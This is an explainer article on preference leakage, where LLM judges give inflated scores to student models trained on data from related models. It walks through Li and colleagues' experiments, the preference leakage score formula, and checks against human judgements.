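# Preference leakage: when an AI judge scores models trained on a related model's outputs

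## What preference leakage is and how it arises

Preference leakage is a source of error in the automatic evaluation of large language models. Developers often train a new model on text that a stronger model wrote, then have a strong model grade the new model's answers. If the model that wrote the text and the model that grades the answers are the same or closely related, the new model can receive a better grade than its answers deserve. Li, Sun and colleagues named the effect in *Preference Leakage* (February 2025) and found it in most of the model pairs they tested.

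The data generator, or teacher, is the model that supplies the training material. The student is the model that learns from this material, and the judge is the model that grades the student's answers.

### From training data to a score

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, built a typical pipeline to compare human and machine-made training data. Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a small open model, wrote both sides of short conversations, starting with a user's message in the voice of a randomly drawn persona. For the last turn of each conversation, it wrote two candidate replies. Another model, Qwen-3-32B, compared the two replies 32 times in shuffled order, and the majority vote decided which was marked "chosen" and which "rejected". Filtering left 105,005 conversations for general helpfulness and 109,624 for summarization.

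The students were three open base models of seven to eight billion parameters. Their training had two stages, and the first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and so also to a whole answer. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the student, with adjustable weights $\theta$, gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. With $y_w$ as the chosen answer, SFT adjusts the weights to minimize

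$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big],$$

the average negative log-probability of the chosen answers. This quantity falls whenever the student gives more probability to the token that the teacher actually wrote. It makes no difference whether that token states a fact or opens a bulleted list, so the student picks up the teacher's manner along with its content.

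Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the word first had a narrower technical sense, in which the student had to match the teacher's full probability distribution over next tokens. *Lecture 7* of the accompanying course connects the two senses by deriving supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on teacher-written text as an approximation to matching the teacher's distribution over whole answers. On that account, SFT pulls the student towards the teacher's general way of writing.

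The second stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the rejected answer $y_l$ as well:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)\big], \qquad \Delta = r(y_w) - r(y_l), \qquad r(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the student as it stood after SFT, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the student may drift from the frozen copy. The term $r(y)$ is positive when the student gives answer $y$ more probability than the copy does. At the start the student and the copy are identical, so $\Delta$ is zero. The loss falls as the student raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. Earlier methods trained a separate reward model on preferences and then applied reinforcement learning.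 *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to do without either, by rewriting the reward in terms of the student's own probabilities. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation step by step.

With DPO, a teacher model can shape a student by judging replies as well as by writing them. In this pipeline, Qwen-3-32B's verdicts determined which replies the students learned to imitate and which to avoid, so it too counts as a data generator, even though it wrote none of the replies.

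The students were then scored on 2,048 test prompts. For each prompt, a judge read the student's reply and a reference reply in random order and picked the better one. This is a pairwise comparison, and the share of comparisons that a model wins is its win rate. Other studies compare two students with each other instead of using a fixed reference. Banerjee and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b as their judge, an OpenAI model from a different family than either of the models that produced the training data. If they had used Qwen-3-32B again, the same model would have supplied both the verdicts used to train the students and the students' scores, creating the conditions for preference leakage.

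They ran a check with a newer Qwen model, Qwen3.8-27B, which agreed with gpt-oss-20b on 84% of helpfulness comparisons and 66% of summarization comparisons. But an agreement rate is the wrong statistic for preference leakage, because it doesn't distinguish random disagreements, which do little harm to a ranking, from disagreements that mostly favour the students, which would be the problem.

### Why one model does both jobs

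Cost is the most obvious reason. Banerjee and colleagues estimated that a human-labelled training example costs about 1.30 US dollars, against one cent for a synthetic helpfulness example and two cents for a synthetic summarization example. Lambert gives similar figures for 2026, with one piece of human preference data costing from one dollar to more than ten, and a model's verdict less than a cent. Cost also favours using models for evaluation. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced the use of language models as judges, listed the method's two benefits as scalability and explainability (a judge can write out reasons for its verdict).

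The same few models also tend to be the best at both writing training data and judging answers. According to Lambert, strong models now write better training answers than most human writers can supply at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. He says models became reliable enough for both tasks with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) chose DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher because it performed well on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks. *Fisher-R1* (2026), which presents a model for statistical hypothesis testing, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write 4,611 worked analyses and kept 3,851 for supervised fine-tuning. Someone who needs a judge will often reason the same way and choose the strongest model available. Specialized judge models exist, but Lambert reports that few documented training recipes use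 them, because the leading general models already receive extensive training in judging. Li and colleagues observed that many popular benchmarks and research papers relied on GPT-4 both to produce data and to evaluate.

Distillation does not cause preference leakage by itself. The problem arises with open-ended answers, where a judge's verdict is the score. When a test can be scored against known correct answers, a judge's preferences cannot affect the result. The Fisher-R1 researchers used this kind of check to filter analyses, keeping only those whose conclusions matched a known correct answer.

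### The definition

Li and colleagues first modelled their definition of preference leakage on the one for benchmark contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. If $T$ is the training corpus and $E$ the evaluation set, contamination occurs when $T \cap E \neq \varnothing$, meaning that the two share at least one item. By analogy, they wrote preference leakage as $\text{LLM}_G \cap \text{LLM}_J \neq \varnothing$, where $G$ is the data generator, $J$ is the judge and the intersection sign stands for relatedness. This definition requires only that the generator and judge be related, so a pipeline could meet it even if every score were correct.

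For the version published at the International Conference on Learning Representations, under the same title, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) defined the effect by what happens to the score. In compact notation, preference leakage occurs when

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[S_J(y \mid x)\big] \;>\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[S_{J'}(y \mid x)\big], \qquad \text{where } G \sim J \text{ and } G \not\sim J'.$$

The prompt $x$ comes from the test, and $y$ is the student's answer. $S_J(y \mid x)$ is the score that judge $J$ gives the answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and answers. The sign $\sim$ means "is related to". $J$ is a judge related to the data generator, and $J'$ is an unrelated judge of equal ability. In words, the student's expected score is higher under the related judge than under the unrelated one.

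Both sides of the inequality use the same student and the same distribution of answers, so a student does not satisfy it just by writing well, provided that $J'$ judges accurately. Suppose a student should win 70 of 100 comparisons, but $J'$ is so weak that it decides half of them at random. It will award the student about 60 wins, 35 from the cases it judges properly and 25 from the random ones. A competent, unbiased related judge awards 70, so the inequality holds even though no preference has leaked. A weak $J'$ can also hide leakage. If the student should win only 30 comparisons, $J'$ awards about 40, which would hide a real inflation of ten points by the related judge.

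Judges make enough errors for this to matter. In Banerjee and colleagues' check on 50 helpfulness comparisons, two human annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time, and the judge agreed with one of them 72% of the time and the other 76%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats a judge's raw win rate as a biased estimate of the win rate people would give. Using votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between the answers of two anonymous models, it found that raw verdicts from language models could distort the ranking derived from human votes.

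Researchers can't obtain a judge that matches another in ability and differs only in its ancestry, so they use approximations. Some average over several outside judges. Others add human labels, as *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, does for judges and generators from the same model or family. It measures how much more a judge prefers its relative's answers than people do, then subtracts the same measure for six control judges. The result was positive for most pairs and criteria. The subtraction removes preferences that all the judges share, such as one for long answers, which would look like favouritism if the judge were compared only with people. However, the control judges may still differ in ability from the judge being tested.

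### How a generator and a judge can be related

The closest tie is identity. GPT-4o writes the training answers, and GPT-4o later compares the student with its rival.

Inheritance means that, of the judge and the model that wrote the student's training data, one was trained on the other's outputs. For example, a small model might be trained on GPT-4o's answers and then write the training data for a student that GPT-4o judges. The student may pick up GPT-4o's habits even though it never trained on GPT-4o's text. Inheritance can also run the other way, where GPT-4o writes the student's training data and the judge is a smaller model trained on GPT-4o's outputs.

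The data generator and the judge are most loosely related when they only belong to the same model family, such as GPT or Gemini. For example, GPT-4o might generate the data and GPT-4 Turbo might judge the student. Li and colleagues propose that in all these cases, the judge's preferences in format, style and wording pass into the synthetic data, and from there into the student.

A judge may also belong to the same family as the student's base model, which is different from being related to the model that generated the training data. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), an evaluation of an AI coach for dental hygiene, chose its five judges to separate these two relationships. Qwen3.8-27B and Granite-4.2-30B came from the families of the student models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 came from the family of the model behind the training data, and Gemma-4-31B and GPT-6.1 Sol had neither connection.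 Only Claude's verdicts could reveal preference leakage in Li and colleagues' sense. If the Qwen judge favoured a student built on Qwen, the cause could be the base model, regardless of which model wrote the training data.

### Self-preference and benchmark contamination

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour answers it wrote itself. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* described the possibility in 2023 as "self-enhancement bias", but had too little data to settle whether it occurred. The evidence is now much firmer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising physicians and then rank all eight answers to each question, without being told who wrote them. All eight models favoured their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models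 did. The effect was slightly weaker when the judges were told who wrote each answer, so something in the text itself was enough to make them favour their own.

In preference leakage, the judge grades answers written by a different model, often a much smaller one with a different base, whose only link to the judge is the material it trained on. This link also distinguishes preference leakage from same-family preference, a judge's tendency to favour answers by other models of its own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studied same-family preference in a fixed panel in which no judge graded itself, and explicitly distinguished it from preference leakage in a training pipeline.

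One of its results nonetheless suggests how a student could benefit. The estimated same-family effect fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, when the analysis accounted for the probability the judge assigned to each text. Judges seem to favour text they might have produced themselves. SFT on a teacher's answers trains a student to write that kind of text, so the student could gain the same advantage. This is an inference from a statistical association, and the panel included no students trained to test it.

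*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) describes benchmark contamination as the appearance of test examples, or close variants of them, in a training corpus, which makes a model look more capable than it is. The fault is in the training data alone, so a contaminated model can score too high even with a flawless judge. In preference leakage, the student model was not trained on the test examples, and the choice of judge inflates its score. Switching to an unrelated judge should remove the inflation caused by preference leakage, but a contaminated model would still benefit from having memorized the questions.

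The usual safeguards against contamination do not address preference leakage. The recipe in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* removes every training prompt that shares a run of 14 consecutive tokens with a test item, then drops responses that reveal the teacher's identity. Neither step changes the style of the remaining answers, and style is one of the things a related judge may reward.

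## The first controlled experiment: three generators, two students, three judges

Li and colleagues designed their main experiment so that the students they compared differed only in their teacher. They drew 30,000 prompts at random from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions, and had GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash and LLaMA-3.3-70B each answer all of them. They then fine-tuned two smaller open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers separately, using the same training settings. This produced three students from each base model, one per teacher.

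The three teachers then served as judges, comparing the students in pairs on two benchmarks of open-ended questions, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions). All three judged every pair, so for each pair, two of the judges had each taught one of the students and the third had taught neither.

Both base models were pretrained versions, which have learned only to continue text, rather than the instruction-tuned versions released as assistants. Developers often instruction-tune models on answers from other language models and rarely disclose which ones. An instruction-tuned student could therefore have traits from an unknown earlier teacher, possibly one of the three judges. All students trained from that base would share those traits, which could mask the differences under study.

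The three teacher models date from 2024, and Mistral-7B from 2023. Gemini-1.5 was no longer available when Li and colleagues ran a later experiment for the same paper, so they had to use Gemini-2.0 instead. The sizes reported below are for the 2023–2024 generation of models.

### The preference leakage score

The preference leakage score (PLS) measures how much more each of two judges favours its own student than the other judge does. Write $W_J(S)$ for the win rate that judge $J$ gives student $S$, and give each student the same letter as its teacher. For student $i$, the mean of the two judges' win rates is

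$$A_i = \frac{W_i(i) + W_j(i)}{2},$$

and $A_j$ is the same mean for student $j$. The score is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_i(i) - A_i}{A_i} + \frac{W_j(j) - A_j}{A_j}\right].$$

Each fraction is the teacher's score for its own student minus the two judges' mean score for that student, divided by that mean.

Li and colleagues work through an example with two Mistral students on AlpacaEval 2.0, one trained on GPT-4o's outputs and the other on Gemini's. GPT-4o gave its own student a win rate of 55.1%, while Gemini gave the same student 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 9.15 points above the mean of the two (45.95%), or 19.9% of that mean. Gemini gave its own student 63.2%, while GPT-4o gave that student 44.9%. Gemini's figure is also 9.15 points above the mean of the two (54.05%), or 16.9% of that mean. The average of 19.9% and 16.9% is 18.4%.

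The distance is 9.15 points both times because AlpacaEval 2.0 has no ties, so one student's loss is the other's win. This allows a simpler formula. Let $d = W_i(i) - W_j(i)$ be the gap between the two judges' win rates for student $i$, and let $a = A_i$ be their mean. Judge $i$ lies $d/2$ above the mean for student $i$. For student $j$, the mean is $1-a$, and judge $j$ lies $d/2$ above that. Therefore

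$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{d}{2a} + \frac{d}{2(1-a)}\right] = \frac{d}{4a(1-a)}.$$

When the students are evenly matched, $a$ is one half, so the denominator is 1 and the score equals the gap in percentage points. In the worked example, $a$ is close to one half, so a gap of 18.3 points gives a score of 18.4%.

That gap combines the biases of both judges, so a score of 18.4% does not mean that either student gained 18 points. If GPT-4o and Gemini were equally biased, each would have added about nine points to its own student's win rate.

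When the students are unevenly matched, the score is larger than the gap. LLaMA gave its Mistral student a 39.5% win rate against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave the same student 22.6%. That 16.9-point gap is smaller than the one in the worked example, but the score is higher, at 19.8%. This scaling makes sense because when one student is much better, fewer comparisons are close enough for a judge's preference to decide them, so the same difference in preference changes fewer verdicts. The score is roughly a quarter of the difference between the two judges' log-odds, where the odds are the win rate divided by the loss rate. But it can mislead a reader who takes it for percentage points. At a mean win rate of 90%, a five-point gap gives a score of almost 14%.

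### Results

The table gives the scores for the original three pairs of judges and for three more that Li and colleagues formed by adding Claude-3.5-Sonnet.

| Pair of teachers and judges | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Mistral-7B, average | Qwen-2.5-14B, Arena-Hard | Qwen-2.5-14B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Qwen-2.5-14B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% | 37.1% | 18.6% | 27.9% |
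| LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini-1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% | 16.4% | 25.4% | 18.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 | −1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o and Claude-3.5 | 12.2% | 8.6% | 10.4% | 13.0% | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Gemini-1.5 and Claude-3.5 | 16.5% | 7.1% | 11.8% | 18.5% | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| LLaMA-3.3 and Claude-3.5 | −4.4% | −2.6% | −3.5% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 0.9% |

Among the original pairs, the averages range from −0.1% to 27.9%. The two large scores for each base model both involve Gemini, so one unusual judge might have produced the whole effect. That seems less likely because the GPT-4o and Claude pair also scores above 10% with both kinds of student. Pairing LLaMA with either GPT-4o or Claude, however, gives scores near zero.

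Scores tend to be higher on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval 2.0. Li and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard has harder questions or a different mix of question types, but how the score handles ties could explain much of the difference. Arena-Hard allows ties, and the published scores count only outright wins, so ties lower both students' win rates. The formula then divides the gap between the judges by a smaller number, which can raise the score.

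Recalculating the scores from the published win rates, with each tie counted as half a win for both students, lowers the average Arena-Hard score for the original three pairs and two base models from 17.3% to 12.9%, about the same as the 13.2% for AlpacaEval 2.0. For GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral students, the score falls from 28.7% to 17.7%. The effect remains, but the recalculated scores give little reason to think Arena-Hard is more vulnerable to it than AlpacaEval 2.0.

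### Repetitions and variations

Li and colleagues' paper appeared in the 2025 listings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, a year before its final version. Between versions, they added several checks and corrected one figure. The Arena-Hard score for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and LLaMA changed from −6.7% to −1.5%, which matches the underlying win rates.

One of these was a bootstrap test, which estimates how much a result depends on the particular questions in a benchmark. The researchers drew 500 questions with replacement from Arena-Hard's 500, so some appeared more than once and others not at all, and recalculated the score. They did this 10,000 times. All four scores that involved Gemini were significantly above zero, three at the 0.1% level and the fourth at the 1% level. The two scores for GPT-4o and LLaMA were not significantly above zero.

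The fourth of those Gemini scores, for LLaMA and Gemini with Mistral students, is 7.4% in the bootstrap table but 13.1% in the main results, and the difference is unexplained. Three repetitions of the experiment produced a mean of 12.9% for the same pair, with a standard deviation below one point, so 7.4% appears to be the outlier. Both figures are positive, but the size of this effect is less certain than that of the others.

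Those repetitions covered all three original pairs with Mistral students on both benchmarks. The scores barely moved, with a largest standard deviation of about 1.1 points. Li and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the students each time or only repeated the judging. If they only repeated the judging, the small spread shows that the judges were consistent, but not how much a new training run would change the result.

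Rewording the instructions to the judges had a larger effect on some scores:

| Pair, Mistral-7B students | AlpacaEval 2.0, original prompt | AlpacaEval 2.0, reworded | Arena-Hard, original prompt | Arena-Hard, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 | 18.4% | 16.5% | 28.7% | 38.7% |
| LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini-1.5 | 19.8% | 17.9% | 13.1% | 15.8% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 | 1.4% | −1.2% | −1.5% | 4.5% |

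The two pairs with Gemini stayed clearly positive. But new wording alone caused a change of ten points, about as large as some of the differences between pairs, so small differences in the main table deserve little weight.

Li and colleagues also repeated the experiment in Chinese with GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers and judges. They generated answers to Chinese instructions, trained Qwen-3-8B on them and tested it on Chinese versions of both benchmarks. The average score was 32.1%, against 25.7% for the same base model in English. The score was lower in Chinese than in English on AlpacaEval (12.3% against 17.4%) but higher on Arena-Hard (51.8% against 33.9%). The effect is therefore not confined to English, though the results don't reliably show whether it is stronger in Chinese.

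### Which judge is wrong?

These checks all concern the score's stability, but a stable score can have several explanations. PLS measures disagreement between two judges, not which judge is wrong. In the worked example, GPT-4o gave its student 55.1% and Gemini gave it 36.8%. PLS would be 18.4% whether the correct figure was 55.1%, in which case GPT-4o would be unbiased and the whole gap would come from Gemini's error, or 36.8%, in which case the whole gap would come from GPT-4o's.

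Shared bias is even harder to see. Suppose two students deserve equal win rates, but both judges favor the first student's style and give it a 70% win rate. The gap and the score are both zero, even though each judge is off by 20 percentage points.

The definition of preference leakage in the final version of the paper avoids part of this difficulty because it compares a related judge with an unrelated one. PLS instead compares two judges, each related to one of the contestants. But the experiment also includes a third judge with no student in the pair, and using its verdicts as the baseline comes closer to the definition. The next table uses the published AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates to show how many more points each judge gave its own student than the third judge did.

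| Judge and its own student | Teacher of the opposing student | Third judge | Mistral-7B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5 | GPT-4o | LLaMA-3.3 | +12.7 | +13.1 |
| Gemini-1.5 | LLaMA-3.3 | GPT-4o | +20.5 | +23.9 |
| GPT-4o | Gemini-1.5 | LLaMA-3.3 | +5.6 | +5.4 |
| GPT-4o | LLaMA-3.3 | Gemini-1.5 | −4.2 | −1.8 |
| LLaMA-3.3 | GPT-4o | Gemini-1.5 | +5.5 | +4.0 |
| LLaMA-3.3 | Gemini-1.5 | GPT-4o | −3.6 | −7.2 |

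Gemini favoured its own students by a wide margin in every comparison, with a gap of 11 to 16 points on Arena-Hard when ties count as half wins. Results for the other two judges were mixed. GPT-4o gave its own students a higher win rate than LLaMA did when they faced Gemini's students, but a slightly lower one than Gemini did when they faced LLaMA's. LLaMA gave its own students a lower win rate than GPT-4o did when they faced Gemini's students, but a higher one than Gemini did when they faced GPT-4o's.

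Gemini gave its Mistral student a 77.4% win rate against LLaMA's student, compared with 56.9% from GPT-4o and 60.5% from LLaMA. Random errors by a weak judge do not explain this difference, because they pull a win rate towards 50%. Gemini must have been consistently biased towards its own student, against LLaMA's, or both.

When GPT-4o's students faced LLaMA's, Gemini gave LLaMA's students the lowest win rates of the three judges, even though none of its own students were competing. This is some evidence that Gemini tends to score LLaMA's students low. That tendency could account for part of the 20.5 and 23.9 points in the table, but not for Gemini's margin of about 13 points when its students faced GPT-4o's.

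### The GPT-4o and LLaMA pair

A score near zero for GPT-4o and LLaMA could mean that neither judge favours its own student, or that the two have similar preferences. In the first version of the paper, Li and colleagues proposed a form of the second explanation, in which GPT-4o favours the style of LLaMA models, LLaMA's students inherit that style, and GPT-4o's preference for them offsets its preference for its own students.

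The win rates offer some support. In the AlpacaEval 2.0 contests between LLaMA's and Gemini's students, GPT-4o gave LLaMA's Mistral student a win rate of 43.1% and its Qwen student 50.1%, while LLaMA gave them only 39.5% and 42.9%. So LLaMA's students did better with GPT-4o, which had no student in these contests, than with their own teacher. These comparisons show only which of two answers a judge preferred, so it is also possible that GPT-4o disfavored Gemini's students.

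Li and colleagues looked for independent evidence in MT-Bench, an older benchmark with verdicts from both GPT-4 and people. LLaMA-2 won 79.5% of its comparisons with a group of other models when GPT-4 judged, and 73.6% when people did. The difference is modest and involves earlier models than those in the experiment. The revised paper omits this argument.

On Arena-Hard, the score for the Qwen students is near zero even though GPT-4o and LLaMA disagreed substantially as judges. GPT-4o gave its own student 57.4% outright wins against LLaMA's, while LLaMA gave it 39.0%. The formula converts this difference to 19.1% for GPT-4o. LLaMA gave its own student fewer wins than GPT-4o did, 9.2% against 13.0%, which converts to −17.1% for LLaMA. The score is the average of the two, 1.0%.

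LLaMA gave both students fewer wins because it scored 51.8% of comparisons as ties, compared with 29.6% for GPT-4o. Whether the judges really disagree about the students therefore depends on how ties are interpreted. If each tie counts as half a win, the score rises to 8.5%. If ties are excluded, GPT-4o's student wins 81.5% of comparisons with GPT-4o as judge and 80.9% with LLaMA, and the score is again 1.0%.

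AlpacaEval 2.0 has no ties, so its results are easier to interpret. GPT-4o gave its Mistral student a 61.6% win rate against LLaMA's, LLaMA gave GPT-4o's student 60.3%, and Gemini, which had no student in the contest, gave it 65.8%. The two related judges agree closely on this benchmark, and neither appears to have inflated its own student's score by much, unless Gemini shares whatever bias they have.

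### The human check

Human verdicts can help separate a shared bias from a correct judgement. Li and colleagues had three trained annotators independently compare the Mistral students' answers to 100 random questions from AlpacaEval 2.0, and used a majority vote to settle each comparison. The annotators' average agreement was 78.6%, so their verdict is an imperfect standard.

The following win rates are for the student named first, on the same 100 questions:

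| Students compared | People | GPT-4o | Gemini-1.5 | LLaMA-3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's against Gemini's | 53.0% | 58.4% | 40.2% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o's against LLaMA's | 62.0% | 67.8% | 76.2% | 72.1% |
| LLaMA's against Gemini's | 36.0% | 46.0% | 17.1% | 39.0% |

Gemini's verdicts were the furthest from the human ones in all three contests, differing by 15.3 points on average. GPT-4o's differed by 7.1 points and LLaMA's by 5.6. LLaMA was closest in the two contests that involved Gemini's student, and GPT-4o in the other. Li and colleagues concluded that Gemini was the most biased towards its students, followed by GPT-4o and then LLaMA. They suggested that a teacher with a more distinctive style may give its students more to imitate, and so may find more to reward when it judges them.

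The comparison with human judgments supports the claim that Gemini favours its own student. Gemini gave its student 12.8 points more than people did against GPT-4o's student, and 18.9 points more against LLaMA's. But it also gave LLaMA's student 14.2 points less than people did against GPT-4o's, a contest in which Gemini had no student. Some of the gap between Gemini's judgments and people's therefore reflects a difference in preferences that need not come from the training data Gemini generated.

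The evidence that GPT-4o favoured its own student is weaker. It gave that student 5.4 and 5.8 points more than people did in its two contests, but it also differed from people by 10 points in the contest between LLaMA's and Gemini's students, neither of which was its own. LLaMA gave its own student three points more than people did in one contest and ten points less in the other.

With only 100 questions, many of these differences could be due to chance. If a judge disagrees with the human majority on 30 of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference between their win rates is about 5.5 points. A difference is unlikely to be due to chance only if it reaches roughly 11 points, and only Gemini's three differences are that large.

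The sample may also be unrepresentative. On its 100 questions, LLaMA as judge gave GPT-4o's student a 72.1% win rate against LLaMA's own student, but on all 805 questions it gave 60.3%. On the sample, both LLaMA and GPT-4o favoured GPT-4o's student more than people did, and PLS cannot detect this kind of shared leaning. For this pairing, the PLS formula gives about −5% on the sample, even though GPT-4o's verdict was 5.8 points more favourable to its own student than the human verdict was.

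## How the effect varies with relatedness, data and training method

After the main experiment, Li and colleagues varied the relationship between generator and judge, the mix of training data and the training method to find out what makes preference leakage stronger or weaker. To limit costs, they ran these tests only on the Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5.

This pair had a preference leakage score (PLS) of 23.6% in the main experiment, the highest of any pair of Mistral students, and much of that came from Gemini's preference for its own student. A large initial effect makes a decrease easier to see, but the results may not carry over to other pairs, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA, whose score was already close to zero. Li and colleagues gave no margins of error for these follow-up experiments. Since rewording the judges' instructions had changed this pair's Arena-Hard score by ten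 points, a difference of a few points between two conditions may be noise.

### Relatedness

| Relationship between data generator and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

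In the inheritance experiments, each student trained on text from a small model that had trained on a judge's text, not on the judge's text itself. GPT-4o wrote answers to 30,000 prompts, and a first Mistral model trained on them. That model then wrote 30,000 answers, and a second Mistral model trained on those. Li and colleagues built a matching chain from Gemini, and GPT-4o and Gemini compared the final models from the two chains. The first Mistral model answered the prompts it had already trained on in one version of the experiment, and new prompts from the same collection in the other.

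The average scores were slightly below the score for direct training. On AlpacaEval 2.0 they were higher, at 20.7% and 26.3% against 18.4%. The whole decrease came from Arena-Hard, where ties can distort the score. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that an extra generation weakens the effect.

New prompts also produced a slightly higher score than repeated ones. If copied wording caused the effect, repeated prompts should have scored higher, because a student should reproduce its teacher's wording most closely on prompts it has already seen. The difference could be chance, but the high score with new prompts suggests that the first student had learned its teacher's general style and passed it on.

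One weakness is that both generations were Mistral-7B. Because the second student started from the same weights as the first, it may have picked up the first student's habits more easily than a student with a different base would. Li and colleagues also tested only generators that descend from the judge, not judges trained on the generator's outputs.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports related evidence from models that process images as well as text. LLaVA-1.5, as a judge, tended to favour two later LLaVA models that inherited much of its training pipeline. Models based on Qwen also tended to favour one another, in 9 of the 12 combinations of judge and candidate. The Qwen result is weak evidence, because 12 coin tosses would produce nine or more heads about 7% of the time. In both cases the judge and the candidate shared an origin, which is a different link from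 training on a related model's answers.

In the family experiments, GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-flash still wrote the training data, but other models from their families judged the student models. The preference leakage score was 8.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini-1.5-pro as judges, which Li and colleagues count as the same series as the generators. It was 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini-1.0-pro. Li and colleagues attribute the lower score to differences in architecture and training data.

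The older judges were also weaker, however, and noisier verdicts lower the score even when a judge's preferences are just as strong. Suppose that a judge decides a share $n$ of its comparisons by tossing a coin. A win rate $W$ then becomes

$$W' = (1-n)W + \frac{n}{2}.$$

If both judges pick the winner at random in a fraction $n$ of comparisons, the gap between their win rates is multiplied by $1-n$. The preference leakage score (PLS) equals that gap when the students are evenly matched, so it falls by the same proportion. For noise alone to reduce the score from 8.9% to 2.8%, the older judges would have to pick at random in about 69% of comparisons, assuming the newer judges never did.

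They were probably not that much weaker. The benchmark *RewardBench* (2024) tests how well models pick the better of two answers. In one set of its results, a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 70.2 and GPT-3.5-turbo scored 65.2. Guessing would score 50, so GPT-3.5-turbo's margin over guessing was about three-quarters of GPT-4 Turbo's. If the leakage score shrank in the same proportion, it would fall from 8.9% to about 6.7%, which would account for roughly a third of the observed drop. This estimate assumes that GPT-3.5-turbo's extra errors were random and that Gemini-1.0-pro was weaker than Gemini-1.5-pro by a similar amount.

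Weaker judges may also show less favouritism. After controlling for answer quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, but weaker Claude models such as Claude-v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet barely did. If GPT and Gemini models follow the same pattern, the older judges might have shown little favouritism even towards models trained on their own outputs.

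The drop from 23.6% to 8.9% is also hard to interpret because replacing a judge with a related model changes the judge's preferences as well as its relationship to the generator. Gemini-1.5-flash favoured its own student models unusually strongly, so almost any replacement might have lowered the score.

The win rates from the main experiment show how much the score depends on the choice of judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the two same-series judges, GPT-4o and Gemini, give a score of 7.6%. For the same two students, replacing Gemini with LLaMA, which taught neither student, gives 5.6%, and replacing GPT-4o with LLaMA gives 12.9%. A score of about 7.6% can therefore occur even when one of the judges is unrelated to the generators. Li and colleagues could have measured this background level by having several unrelated judges compare the students.

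Studies of family ties outside the training pipeline also disagree. *Play Favorites* found no same-family preference in Llama and Mistral models, whereas *Who Judges Matters* found one in its panel. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, neither the Qwen judge nor the Granite judge favoured its own family's older, smaller model. The only clear difference from the control, a Gemma judge, was that the Qwen judge leaned more towards the Granite model on correctness, the opposite of a same-family preference.

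The evidence that leakage survives an extra generation of training is thus better than the evidence for a smooth decline as the tie loosens.

### Share of the training data

Training sets often combine one model's answers with text from other sources. To simulate this, Li and colleagues took 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of each generator's answers and added other material until the training set again had 30,000 examples. In one version, the added examples came from three human-written datasets (OASST, LIMA and MOSS). In the other, they were the original answers in UltraFeedback, which came from various models, including WizardLM and Falcon. They then fine-tuned the students and had GPT-4o and Gemini judge them as before.

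The leakage score rose roughly in proportion to the generator's share of the training data. Li and colleagues found no threshold below which the effect disappeared, and concluded that even a small amount of a generator's text can cause leakage.

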